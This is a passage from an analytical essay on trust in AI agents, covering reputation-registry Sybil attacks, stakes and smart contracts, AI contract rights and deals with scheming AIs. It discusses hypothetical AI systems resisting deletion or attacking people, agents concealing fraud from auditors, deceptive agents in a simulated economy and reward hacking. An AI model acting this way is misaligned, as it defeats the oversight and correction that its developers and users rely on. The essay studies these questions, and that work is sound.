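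A limit of 100 would prevent this, but cheating would still be cheap. The supplier would need 27 fake ratings of 100, which would cost about seven cents on Base.

**Each rating must come from a real interaction.** On every network, at least 95% of ratings came without proof of payment or a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment x402 uses. They could have paid another way, and a reviewer who only tests whether an agent responds has no reason to buy anything. But many ratings show little sign that the reviewer even tested the agent. In Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), an agent on Ethereum received 100 for "privacy", with a comment that audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence. An agent on Base had received the same score and the same sentence a day earlier. Neither comment mentions anything the agent did.

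**Faking a score must cost more than it can earn.** The typical agent on Base needed only one extra rating, costing $0.0027, to push its average past 90. The median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, about 259 times as much. That ratio overstates the incentive to cheat, because a seller keeps only the profit and would have made some sales anyway. Seventy cents is also little reason to cheat. More importantly, cheating costs no more for a large order than for a small one, so a fraction of a cent could help a dishonest supplier win a hospital contract.

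### How the study flagged Sybils

Owners can easily evade the ban on rating their own agents by opening a new wallet and posting the rating from there. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such groups by tracing the first funds in each reviewer's wallet back to their source. A new wallet usually needs some currency to pay network fees, so somebody has to fund it. The researchers flagged reviewers whose funds came from the same source.

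The method is reasonable, but it can flag honest reviewers. If two hospitals bought their first currency from the same exchange, the exchange might have sent it to both from one wallet, and they would look like a single reviewer. Xiong and colleagues exclude funding from smart contracts, but they do not say that they excluded exchanges, and they give no error rate. The 90.6% figure for Base is therefore the share of reviewers with a common source of funds, and some of them may be honest.

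The behaviour of the largest groups is harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that network. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then did nothing more. The flagging rule leaves out funding from contracts, so it can miss groups like this one as well as flag innocent ones.

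Some of the flagged ratings look too low to be flattery. In the large group on BNB Smart Chain, 73% of the scores were exactly 70. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the typical score rose by about ten points on that network and nine on Base. It fell by seven on Ethereum, where flagged ratings had gone mostly to agents that offered a service. The low scores might come from rivals or from an automated service that rates agents in bulk. A buyer doesn't need to know which, because 20 wallets run by one operator represent at most one opinion.

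On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and flagged reviewers posted 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such a claim doesn't show that a rating is genuine, because anyone can enter a false proof. Yet when they traced 669 of these claims, each matched a payment on the ledger, nearly always to the same escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until the job is done. So around 600 flagged ratings seem to be linked to real payments. Some owners may have been hiring their own agents to build up a record, or the method may have flagged real customers, but the study does not settle which.

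If the flagged ratings were removed, about 5,500 of the 34,461 rated agents would still have at least one rating. Even if half of the flags were mistaken, a buyer's agent could not tell which ones, so it would have little reason to rely on an average rating.

### Repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes. A program on the ledger could carry out parts of most of them, but nearly all would also require buyers to trust somebody.

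| Repair | What a program could do alone | What needs a trusted party |
|---|---|---|
| Separate working agents from reserved numbers | Check that an agent links to a file | Opening the file and testing the service |
| Give each tag a unit and a range | Reject ratings outside the range | Choosing the tags and ranges |
| Use a median or trimmed average, and limit each reviewer's influence | All of it | Nothing, if the limit applies to wallets |
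| Require evidence of a real dealing | Confirm a payment on the ledger | Confirming a delivery or a bank transfer |
| Make influence cost more as the stakes rise | Weight ratings by the reviewer's payments | Judging disputes, if reviewers put down deposits |
| Limit influence by person instead of by wallet | Group wallets by who funded them | Recognising exchanges, or vouching for identities |

The repair that needs no trusted party, taking the median rating, is useful but weak. One absurd rating has little effect on the median, but a cheat can outnumber the honest reviewers. If nine honest reviewers gave a supplier 60, ten fake ratings of 90 would raise the median to 90 and cost about three cents in rating fees on Base.

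Proof of payment can fail too, because an owner with two wallets can buy from its own agent and get most of the money back. In the Ethereum Magicians discussion, the developer of a product called AgentBond claims that nobody can fake its scores, since they come from completed payments and disputes on the ledger. But an owner could pay its own agent for 30 jobs and never raise a dispute.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, would halve the score of an agent with one rating and count the score in full only once the agent had 1,024 ratings. This would protect buyers from an agent with two lucky reviews, but a cheat could post 1,024 ratings on Base for less than $3. The extension would also let whoever holds a special role deduct points for misconduct, so buyers would have to trust that person's judgement.

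The ledger doesn't record whether two wallets belong to different people. A hospital association could vouch for its members' wallets, and a hospital's agent could count only ratings from those wallets. The registry already allows this, and it might work well. The hospital would then be trusting the association, and the registry would supply a common format for the members' ratings.

### What defenders can say

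The study covers an incomplete system in which nobody had put the validation registry into use on the three networks by 13 May. A developer in the forum discussion had, however, connected a validation service to a test network. Validation could help a buyer of computing work, because a validator can repeat the work. It would help a buyer of saline less, since no calculation can show that the bags reached the ward.

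The designers also warned that fake reviewers could inflate the raw average score, and wrote that they expected other people to build systems for judging reviewers. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this but found that no such system had yet emerged. They do not show that anyone lost money by relying on a false score, and they leave that question to later work.

Early numbers may be a poor guide to a mature registry. When registration is cheap, speculators reserve names they may never use, as they did with web addresses. Some mass registration is more routine. One platform's account on Base, for example, registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate wallets.

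Much of what agents do is also not recorded on the ledger. People who replied to OB-David made this point, and one suggested that agents could be checking and trusting each other elsewhere. OB-David agreed that a lot of activity probably goes unrecorded because of Ethereum's high fees. This is a good reason not to conclude that few agents deal with each other, but a buyer's agent that consults the registry can still use only the ratings recorded there.

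### What an honest rating would show

Suppose the registry fixed all this, and 200 real hospitals had each bought gloves from a supplier's agent and reported no problems. If their orders were a fair sample, the agent probably gets fewer than 1.5% of such orders wrong. As with the hospital's own agent, that is useful evidence of how it handles glove orders but weak evidence of how it would behave in a saline shortage, when the supplier might have ten customers who urgently need each bag.

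Another participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion doubted that ratings of AI agents could mean anything, because an agent's output is never quite the same twice. This goes too far, since a human purchasing officer doesn't repeat herself exactly either, and an employer can still learn something from her record. The objection is stronger when the agent has changed. Ratings are attached to an agent's number in the registry, and the firm behind that number can replace the model without changing anything on the ledger.

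The owner can change as well. Liu counted 1,961 transfers among the first 10,000 agents in roughly the first two weeks. Some were probably platforms handing agents to their users. But under ERC-8004, an agent's ratings stay with its identity when that identity is transferred, so a careless firm could buy a careful firm's reputation. The ETHOS plan would make certificates non-transferable for this reason.

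Reviewers can also rate only what they notice, so two hundred honest customers could all give full marks to a supplier that was secretly overcharging them. Some ratings cover even less. Quicknode displays an "accuracy" score of 89 from a reviewer who looked at an agent's stated role and files and checked that it responded, but mentioned no completed job.

A good reputation can help predict how a supplier will behave, because a supplier that wants future orders has an incentive to protect it. Russell Hardin would count that incentive as a ground for trust. It lasts only while the future orders are worth more than the gain from cheating. A supplier could fill 50 small orders perfectly, then take payment for one very large order and deliver nothing. It could then register a new agent, with no bad ratings, for another small fee.

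## Contracts, stakes and agreements with AI systems

A supplier can escape a bad reputation by registering again, so several plans for trade between AI agents require a stake, which is money or tokens that a party deposits in advance and loses if someone proves that it cheated. A contract sets out the terms.

"Contract" has three meanings in these plans. A smart contract is code that carries out terms. Economists use the word for an incentive scheme, which ties what someone earns to what they do. In law and ordinary life, a contract is a promise between parties who can hold each other to it.

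The hospital might have all three with its software firm. A program could release the monthly fee if the agent had been running 99% of the time, the firm could earn a tenth of what the agent saved on supplies, and both sides could sign an agreement that the hospital could enforce in court. But each kind can exist without the others. Developers train many models with a reward function, a formula that scores their behaviour, which is an incentive scheme even though nobody has promised the models anything. The expectations that Jacovi and colleagues call contracts are looser still, since they need no code, payment or promise.

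### A social contract on a ledger

*Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) proposes a "social contract" between people and AI agents, written into blockchain programs. Chaffer also worked on the ETHOS plan. Gemach D.A.T.A. I is an AI agent that collected material for the literature review. The human authors checked what it found, and say they listed it as an author to start a discussion, not to argue that AI systems should be authors.

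Under the plan, AI agents and people would both earn tokens. An agent might earn them by checking data for an oracle or managing someone's investments well, and people would earn them by providing good data, training agents or giving useful feedback. Smart contracts would distribute the rewards, and anyone could check the ledger to see who had received what. People and agents with good records would also get non-transferable tokens that gave them access to more valuable tasks and a say in running the system.

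At the hospital, the purchasing agent might earn a token for each order the ward accepts, and nurses might earn one for each report of a torn glove. Both would then gain from better purchases to some extent. But nurses paid by the report have a reason to send more reports, accurate or not, and an agent paid for accepted orders has a reason to make its orders awkward to reject.

Chaffer and colleagues describe the paper as speculative. They built and tested nothing, and write that only studies in real settings could show whether the framework has any value. They also cite a study in which algorithms failed to cooperate under risky conditions where people still sometimes did, and conclude that mixed groups need better incentives.

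The tokens are an incentive scheme, and the programs that pay them are smart contracts. It is less clear who has promised anything to whom. Political philosophers use "social contract" to mean terms that people accept, or would accept if they thought about it. Here, the developer sets an agent's terms, and the agent has no say in them.

### How large a stake has to be

Suppose that a supplier's agent can gain *g* by cheating on an order, that it has a probability *p* of getting caught, and that it then forfeits a stake *S*. If it is honest, it keeps the stake and gains nothing extra. If it cheats, it gains *g* and loses *S* with probability *p*, so on average it gains *g* − *pS*. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when that figure is zero or less:

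pS ≥ g, or equivalently S ≥ g/p

If the supplier could make $1,000 by filling an order with inferior gloves, and the hospital would catch it one time in five, the stake must be at least $5,000 (1,000 ÷ 0.2). At exactly $5,000, the supplier does equally well on average whether or not it cheats, so a careful hospital would ask for a little more.

The required stake depends on the details of the contract. If the supplier also has to give back the $1,000 when it is caught, it profits only in the 80% of cases where it escapes, and a stake of $4,000 is enough. Mistaken accusations raise the required stake. Suppose an honest supplier has a 5% chance of losing its stake because a scanner miscounts the boxes. Cheating then adds only 15 percentage points to the risk, so the stake has to be about $6,700. An honest supplier would lose an average of $333 per order to scanner errors, and would probably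 raise its prices or stop selling to the hospital.

A stake also has to cover all of a supplier's open orders. A supplier with ten open orders and one $5,000 stake could cheat on all of them and make $10,000. Somebody would probably catch it at least once (an 89% chance, if the ten checks are independent), but it would lose only the $5,000.

### Whose money, and who cares about it

In the formula, the supplier's agent is a single party that decides, gains and loses. In practice, the stake usually belongs to a firm. A firm that could lose $5,000 has a reason to test its agent and correct it, which may be all the hospital needs. The stake does much less to deter a sales manager who keeps the commission on the inferior gloves whatever happens, or an owner who borrowed the deposit and is willing to let the company fail.

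It is doubtful whether the model itself values tokens. Chaffer and colleagues note that developers can train agents through rewards and penalties, and propose tokens as a reward for good performance. But a training reward is used to adjust the model, while a token paid into the agent's wallet after training does not change it. The token can influence the agent only if somebody links it to the agent's behavior, for instance by instructing the agent to protect its balance or by using its earnings as a reward when training the next version. The hospital could test this link by checking whether the agent breaks fewer rules with $5,000 at stake than with $50.

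Training an agent on its earnings may also teach it to earn tokens in ways nobody wanted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to score highly by circling the targets and never finishing the race.

### Getting caught

As the chance of detection falls toward zero, the necessary stake grows without limit. If the chance is one in a hundred, deterring the $1,000 fraud requires a stake of $100,000. No stake can deter a breach that nobody could ever detect, and a secret commission may be almost undetectable.

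Someone must also be able to prove a breach to whoever enforces the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish facts that nobody can observe from facts that the parties can observe but cannot prove to the enforcer at reasonable cost. The nurses may know that a supplier's gloves tear but have no way to prove it to a smart contract. In the formula, *p* is the chance that the supplier loses its stake, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody notices the breach.

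The agent can also lower *p*, the chance that it loses its stake. Suppose it can spend $100 to hide an overcharge among several invoices, which cuts that chance from 20% to 5%. With $5,000 at stake, its expected loss falls from $1,000 to $250, and the agent now gains $650 on average from the fraud. A larger stake would give it even more reason to hide the fraud. A hospital that raises the stake therefore also needs to protect the records it would use to catch the agent.

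An agent might attack the program that holds the stakes. Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that AI agents could find and exploit flaws in smart contracts. If a thousand suppliers each deposit $5,000 in a program with such a flaw, an attacker could steal as much as $5 million. Developers can use the same kind of agent to look for flaws before they release the code, but a single serious flaw that they miss is enough for an attacker.

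### Separating the agent from its judge

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes dividing up agents' work to make cheating easier to catch. Ruan argues that existing systems have a "logic monopoly", in which the same agent plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. The proposed remedy copies the separation of powers in a constitution. One branch writes the rules for a task into smart contracts, and a second does the task on attested hardware. A third checks the work before anyone releases the result or takes an irreversible step, and refers disputes to a judicial body run through the ledger. Agents that break the rules can lose their stakes and their income.

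At the hospital, the agent that wrote the specification for catheters could not also choose the supplier or certify that the catheters were suitable. Accountants have long divided duties among people because a clerk who both places orders and signs for deliveries can record deliveries that never happened. Dividing duties among agents makes sense for the same reason, and if it makes cheating more likely to be detected, it also reduces the stake that suppliers have to deposit. But three agents built on the same model may miss the same problems. If the software firm runs all three, it can set them all up to favour the manufacturer that pays it.

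Ruan gives stronger evidence for the problem than for the proposed solution. In one simulated economy cited in the paper, 31.4% of the agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing rewarded deception as such, and they grew rich 234% faster than the honest agents. That suggests agents can learn to cheat where nobody enforces the rules. Ruan works through the three-branch system only in an untested design for cross-border payments. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan belongs to the NetX Foundation, whose project has its own token for the stakes. Ruan also concedes that the theory does not yet explain when everyone involved would accept the judicial body's decisions.

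### What the contract leaves out

A judge needs terms to apply, but no contract covers every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from what economists call a complete contract, an ideal that would specify the reward for every action in every possible situation. People cannot foresee every situation or describe each one clearly, and even where they could, drafting the terms might cost more than it was worth. They also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide when more is known. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

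A smart contract can penalize a supplier for helping in an emergency. Suppose a supplier must deliver 500 bags of saline to a hospital by Friday. A scanner counts the bags, and the contract pays the full price if there are 500. If there are fewer, it pays nothing and takes the supplier's $5,000 stake. On Thursday there is a train crash, and another hospital urgently asks the supplier for 200 bags. The supplier sends them and delivers the other 300 to the first hospital, where they will last until Monday. The contract still takes the stake and pays nothing for the 300 bags. After the next crash, the supplier's AI agent may well refuse to help.

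A month later the supplier delivers 500 bags that expire the following day. The scanner counts 500, so the smart contract pays in full.

In the first case, a purchasing officer would probably have phoned the supplier and agreed to pay for the 300 bags and wait for the rest. If the two sides had quarrelled, a court could have heard the supplier's reason. In the second case, a court would probably have found that medical supplies must be fit to use, even if the contract didn't say so. The hospital should add clauses about emergencies and expiry dates, but these may not cover the next problem, such as a delivery that is within its date but frozen.

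Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incomplete contracts work among people because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms. They imagine a worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. A rule against breaking vases would not be enough, because the vase would hardly matter if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients. They therefore suggest building AI that can work out what the people around it would expect, instead of giving it a fixed list of values.

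Language models have made part of this easier since 2018. A current model would very likely object to buying saline that expires tomorrow, because people have written a great deal about what buyers expect. But the worker will suffer if she breaks that norm, and the model may not. If the firm has trained it to care only about price, it may buy the saline anyway.

Researchers who study contracts also warn against attaching large penalties to whatever is easiest to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who argued that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary, because teachers paid for test scores would neglect things that tests miss, such as creative problem-solving. A hospital that fines a supplier $5,000 for late deliveries and nothing for awkward packaging should expect bags that arrive on time but are awkward to use. If it cannot measure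 how easy the bags are to use, it may do better with a smaller fine for lateness.

### Trading with an AI system

In the examples so far, every agent had a firm behind it that the hospital could hold to its promises. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that some future AI systems should be able to make contracts in their own right, and that this would make people safer. They have in mind systems roughly as capable as people that can carry out long plans and whose goals partly conflict with ours. Such a system would have some chance of escaping human control but could not be sure of winning a fight with people. The hospital's purchasing agent is not this kind of system.

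Under present law, an AI system with its own goals would be its developer's property. The developer could delete or retrain it, and would often want to, because a replacement that shared more of the developer's goals would be worth more. The system could then protect its own goals only by resisting. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and AI can each leave the other side alone or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently.

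| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People score more by attacking whether the AI attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). The same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000, although both would prefer the 3,000 they would get from peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and the result depends only on how they rank.

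Threatening the AI with penalties would not change much. A system that already expects its owner to delete it has little more to lose, so its stake in the deterrence condition is close to zero.

A right not to be deleted would work only for some payoffs. People would still benefit from the AI's work but would have to give it part of the gain. They would need to give it more than the 1,000 it could get by attacking and keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. If they start with a payoff of 5,000, they can give the AI 1,500 and keep 3,500. If they start with 3,999, no division meets both conditions. The AI might also expect people to cancel the right as soon as it became burdensome.

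The two sides also could not rely on a peace treaty, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would remain to hear the case and perhaps nobody would remain to bring it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore turn to small contracts, which courts can enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and sue if it wasn't given the time. In the model each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can trade again and again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would have brought. The AI would need three rights that companies already have. These are the right to make contracts, the right to own property, since otherwise anyone could take its earnings, and the right to sue for damage, since otherwise people could get better terms by threatening to destroy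 it.

### Would trade keep the peace?

The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and suggest that discounting would, in general, only require more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of trades that starts at 3 has a total value of 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06%. At a discount of 0.1% per trade, trading forever is worth 3,000, which is less than the value of attacking.

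Fear has the same effect as impatience. If each side believes the other has a 0.1% chance of attacking before every trade, it can expect to earn only about 3,000 from trading.

The argument holds again if the trades are valuable enough. At 30 per trade, it holds with a discount as high as 0.6%. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous because AI systems could offer medical and scientific discoveries, and they may be right. But the safety of the arrangement then depends on how much trade is worth compared with what an attacker could seize, which we cannot determine from made-up payoffs.

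Even when trade is worth more than an attack, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, each side should choose it only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 50,000, about 2% is enough. Salib and Goldstein think law could help here too, because granting the rights would signal to AI systems that people intended to trade.

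People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI may eventually do every job better than people can, but argue that trade could continue. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of lost work would cost her $500. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines and keep the chips for whatever it valued most. But they concede that an AI short of energy, which people need to survive, would have an incentive to take the energy and let people starve. In less extreme cases, people might still find work for the same reason the accountant does, but it might not pay enough to live on.

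Some evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that economic stakes can promote peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But people share most of their needs with each other, so these results are only suggestive about AI.

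### Objections to AI contract rights

One objection is that nobody could enforce the contracts. A court can make an AI pay damages only if the AI owns something. Salib and Goldstein reply that this is a reason to grant AI systems property rights, since the law could then impose duties on them and make their rights conditional on good behaviour. Unlike the purchasing agent, an AI that owned its deposit and had a use for the money would have something of its own to lose. Copies are a harder problem, because if an AI makes a contract and then copies itself a thousand times, it is unclear who owes the debt. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems no right to replicate, improve themselves or keep comprehensive secrets, but they leave open how to count AI systems.

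Others object that only persons should have such rights, and UNESCO advises against legal personality for AI. But companies make contracts without being conscious. The case for giving AI systems these rights depends only on how the systems would behave, so someone who is sure that AI feels nothing could still accept it.

The objection is stronger when it concerns responsibility. Suppose the hospital's agent could sign contracts in its own name. After a £70,000 overcharge, the software firm might blame the agent, whose account holds £40. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping firms liable for every system they run and reserving contract rights for systems that no firm controls. They would then need a test for whether a firm had lost control of its system that required more than the firm's word.

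The most obvious objection is that wealth would make AI systems more dangerous, because they could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI's decision to attack would depend on whether it could win and whether victory was worth more than continued trade. They imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so any peaceful split that gives both more than 40% is better for both. An AI would have to be extremely powerful to win while losing almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not restrain an AI that could do so and needed nothing from people.

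Gains from trade are a reasonable answer to the fear of an AI attack, but people could also lose their position peacefully. AI systems that traded well for long enough might come to own most of the economy without breaking a contract. People could tax them, but Salib and Goldstein point out that very high taxes would destroy the gains that were supposed to keep the peace.

### Promises that a model could believe

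Some researchers would start by making promises to AI systems that exist before any of this. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers systems that have goals of their own but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. These systems might help people stop a more dangerous one later. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) describes the usual deal, in which the AI agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people promise to compensate it later if they can verify that it complied.

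The AI has to believe the promise. If it loses *c* by helping and expects to receive a reward *R* with probability *q*, accepting makes sense only if *qR* is at least *c*. This is the deterrence condition with a reward in place of a penalty. An AI that thought people had a 20% chance of keeping their word would need an offer worth at least five times what it would lose by helping. *Making deals with early schemers* also concludes, in general terms, that developers must offer more to make up for the AI's doubt.

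An AI system offered a deal would have good reasons to doubt it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems during tests, and that developers control much of what a system sees and believes. A model offered money to reveal its hidden goals might reasonably conclude that the offer is another test.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden suggests three policies a developer could combine. The first is never to lie to a model about deals. The developer would list the situations in which honest negotiation matters most, such as paying a model for evidence about its goals or for showing its full abilities, and would neither lie in those situations nor stage fake ones. Researchers would have to give up some experiments but could still deceive models in most other tests.

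Under the second policy, the developer would publish a string of text and promise never to lie to the model when that string was in its context. The developer would remove the string from users' messages by default, so that a fraudster could not use it, and would train the model to distrust imitations. Finnveden considered using a secret cryptographic key instead, but knows of no way for a language model to check one without outside tools, which someone could tamper with.

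Under the third, the developer would compensate a model that helped people against its own interests, especially if people had deceived it. The developer would keep copies of the model and records of what happened so that people could later work out what they owed it. Finnveden hopes that much more capable AI will eventually help work this out. The compensation might be computing time or money for causes the model favours, with enough oversight to stop the model from using either to seize power.

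All three policies depend on the developer's honesty, and a ledger would only partly reduce that dependence. It could show outsiders that the developer had made a promise, and a smart contract could lock away the payment so that the developer could not withhold it. But the model would learn about the ledger through inputs the developer controls, so a developer that can fake an offer could also fake a ledger. Someone would also have to decide whether the model had kept its side of the agreement, which is another case of the oracle problem.

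*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* notes that AI systems also might not trust human courts to rule against people on their behalf. A developer could avoid this problem by making the promise to a person. For example, it could sign an ordinary contract to pay a trustee $1 million if the model complied, and the trustee could sue if the developer didn't pay. The model would still have to trust the trustee to spend the money as agreed.

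Anthropic's promise to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows is an actual commitment from a developer to its model, but it is much looser than these proposals. It sets no date and no measure of trust, and Anthropic decides when trust has grown enough. Claude cannot sue over it, and it is hard to see who else could. The promise is public, though, so people can criticise the company if it breaks it. Later models would probably learn about the broken promise from their training data, which would give them a reason to doubt the company's next offer.

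## Whether guarantees build trust or replace it

A stake, a locked payment or an outside audit gives a hospital less reason to fear its suppliers and its own agent. People who propose such guarantees often expect them to build trust as well. There are three views on whether they do.

1. Guarantees replace trust. If a guarantee removes the hospital's vulnerability in some matter, the hospital no longer needs to trust anyone about it.
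2. Guarantees support trust. If a guarantee makes the first dealings safe, the hospital can learn how the other party behaves, and may later trust it in matters the guarantee does not cover.
3. Guarantees weaken trust. The other party may take a guarantee as a sign of distrust and behave worse, or the hospital may credit good conduct to the rules and learn nothing about the party itself.

All three can be true of one guarantee. If the hospital caps its agent's spending at £5,000 a day, it does not need to trust the agent to avoid larger losses. It may therefore let the agent order catheters as well as gloves. But it may never find out whether the agent would have stayed within £5,000 without the cap.

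### Security and trust

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2001) defended the first thesis in *Securing Trust Online*. At the time, many security experts and online businesses hoped that better computer security would make people trust the internet. They proposed three kinds of protection: firewalls and passwords to keep intruders out, digital signatures and fingerprint checks to establish identity, and logs to help catch culprits afterwards. Registries and ledgers for AI agents mostly offer the second and third kinds.

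Nissenbaum replied with Baier's point that trusting someone means accepting that he could harm you. A person in a room with a violent psychopath in shackles may feel safe, but she does not trust him. Nissenbaum also thought that trust grows only where there is risk. She drew on Niklas Luhmann, who held that we learn to trust a partner by giving him a chance to abuse our trust and seeing what he does. We cannot learn this way if the partner has no way to cheat.

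The judge Richard Posner would not have minded guarantees replacing trust, which he called "merely an imperfect substitute for information". Nissenbaum answered that certainty limits what people can do. The hospital could be nearly certain about its agent if the agent could buy only 12 products from three approved suppliers, but the agent would then be useless when all three ran out of saline. Nissenbaum thought such limits were justified for flights, banks and nuclear power plants. They may also be justified when the agent buys catheters, but probably not when it searches for emergency saline.

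She also argued that security protects people from the wrong threats, because it keeps strangers out while much of the harm comes from insiders. She cited American figures showing that strangers committed only 22% of murders in which the relationship between killer and victim was known. Her online examples of insiders were respectable companies that tracked their visitors. At the hospital, the insider is the software firm, which can take commissions without altering any record.

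People care about motives as well as results. Nissenbaum cites Tom Tyler's finding that people's reactions to the police and courts depended more on the motives they attributed to officials than on whether they won their cases. If the purchasing manager learns about the commissions, a record of accurate orders will probably not restore her trust in the firm.

Nissenbaum still supported some guarantees. She wanted high security in a few places and minimal safety nets against catastrophe everywhere else, which she said would create the conditions for trust. Her position is close to the second thesis.

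Her argument covers only parties with intentions or interests, and she calls trust in technical systems "confidence". If nobody can trust the hospital's agent in the full sense, there is no such trust for a guarantee about it to replace. The first thesis then applies to the hospital's relations with the firm and its suppliers.

### Institutions and strangers

Sociologists have seen institutions as a source of trust. Becker and Bodó cite one of them, Lynne Zucker, for the idea that the wider environment gives both sides of a deal shared knowledge of the rules. For example, a hospital and a new supplier both know what "sterile" means on a label and which court would hear a dispute, so they can make a first deal without knowing much about each other's character.

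In his 2023 essay *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier separates two kinds of trust that people often confuse. Interpersonal trust is trust in someone's intentions, and it depends on morals and reputation. Social trust is the ability to rely on strangers to behave predictably, and it depends on laws and security technology. Interpersonal trust is enough for asking a friend to take a package across town, but a worldwide delivery service is possible only with social trust.

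Schneier uses taxis to illustrate how social trust grows. Driving a taxi used to be one of the most dangerous jobs in America, and he credits Uber with changing that by constantly monitoring drivers and passengers and having them rate each other. Under Nissenbaum's definition, drivers and passengers don't trust each other much. But Schneier says this kind of confidence is "no more than reliability and predictability", so his disagreement with Nissenbaum is largely about what to call it. De Filippi and colleagues would also call it confidence.

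Social trust has drawbacks because it has to follow rules and ignore most of the context to work for millions of strangers. Schneier notes that the rules can contain prejudice. He says that borrowers once needed to know a banker and now have more choice because lenders use algorithms to decide. A reader commented on the essay that someone rejected by an algorithm has nobody left to appeal to.

Schneier worries mainly that people will treat AI systems as friends when they are services. An assistant that talks like a person invites interpersonal trust, although a company controls it and may use it as a "double agent" against its user. A guarantee can make this worse. A certificate that covers only the accuracy of an agent's orders gives a manager reason to rely on those orders, but she may also take it as evidence that the agent is on her side.

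Schneier wants governments to produce social trust in AI by regulating the companies that build and control it. He complains that lawmakers, including the EU's, regulate AI systems rather than the people behind them. This is too harsh on the EU's AI Act, which puts duties on developers and deployers. He also proposes treating them as fiduciaries, which would go further than the Act. Doctors, lawyers and accountants have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. A software firm with that duty could not take a secret commission, even if the contract didn't mention commissions.

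### What paper contracts do

A fiduciary duty is deliberately open-ended, but a smart contract needs exact terms. Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, argues that people who expect smart contracts to improve on paper ones misunderstand what paper contracts are for. People use paper contracts to manage relationships, often in ways that have little to do with enforcement. Levy describes three of these ways.

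People sometimes put terms in contracts that no court would enforce. Some couples include a financial penalty for infidelity in their prenuptial agreements to show each other what they expect, although many courts refuse to apply it. The practice can also be unfair, as when employers ban employees from working for competitors in places where such bans are void, and employees who don't know this may obey them.

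People also leave terms vague on purpose. In 1963, Stewart Macaulay interviewed businessmen and found that they left much of their dealings unplanned, even when a lot of money was at risk. A partner who insisted on settling every remote possibility seemed distrustful, and might then get only what the contract required. Levy concedes that firms probably negotiate in more detail now.

Finally, people choose not to enforce terms they could enforce. Suppose a supplier owes the hospital £50 for each late delivery, and the purchasing manager waives the charge for two of them. When saline runs short, the supplier may serve her first. A smart contract would have collected the £100, and so might an AI agent told to recover every penalty, but the hospital might then have lost a favour worth far more.

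Kessler and Leider (2011), in *Norms and Contracting*, offer some experimental support for Levy. They let pairs of participants make simple contracts before playing one of four games. The most effective contract always included a "handshake", an unenforceable agreement to do what would be best for both. In three of the games, no contract did better than one with a handshake alone. Kessler and Leider attribute this to agreements setting norms, which people dislike breaking.

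Automatic enforcement can also help people who could never afford to sue. Levy accepts this, but adds that poorer people often depend on the delay and expense of enforcement. Some American lenders have fitted cars with devices that stop them from starting as soon as the borrower misses a payment. A court would have taken longer, and the borrower might have found the money by then.

The hospital could use a smart contract to release payment for ordinary glove deliveries and a vaguer paper contract to cover shortages and substitutes. Levy's objection is strongest when the smart contract is the only agreement and nobody can waive its terms.

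### Control and contracts in experiments

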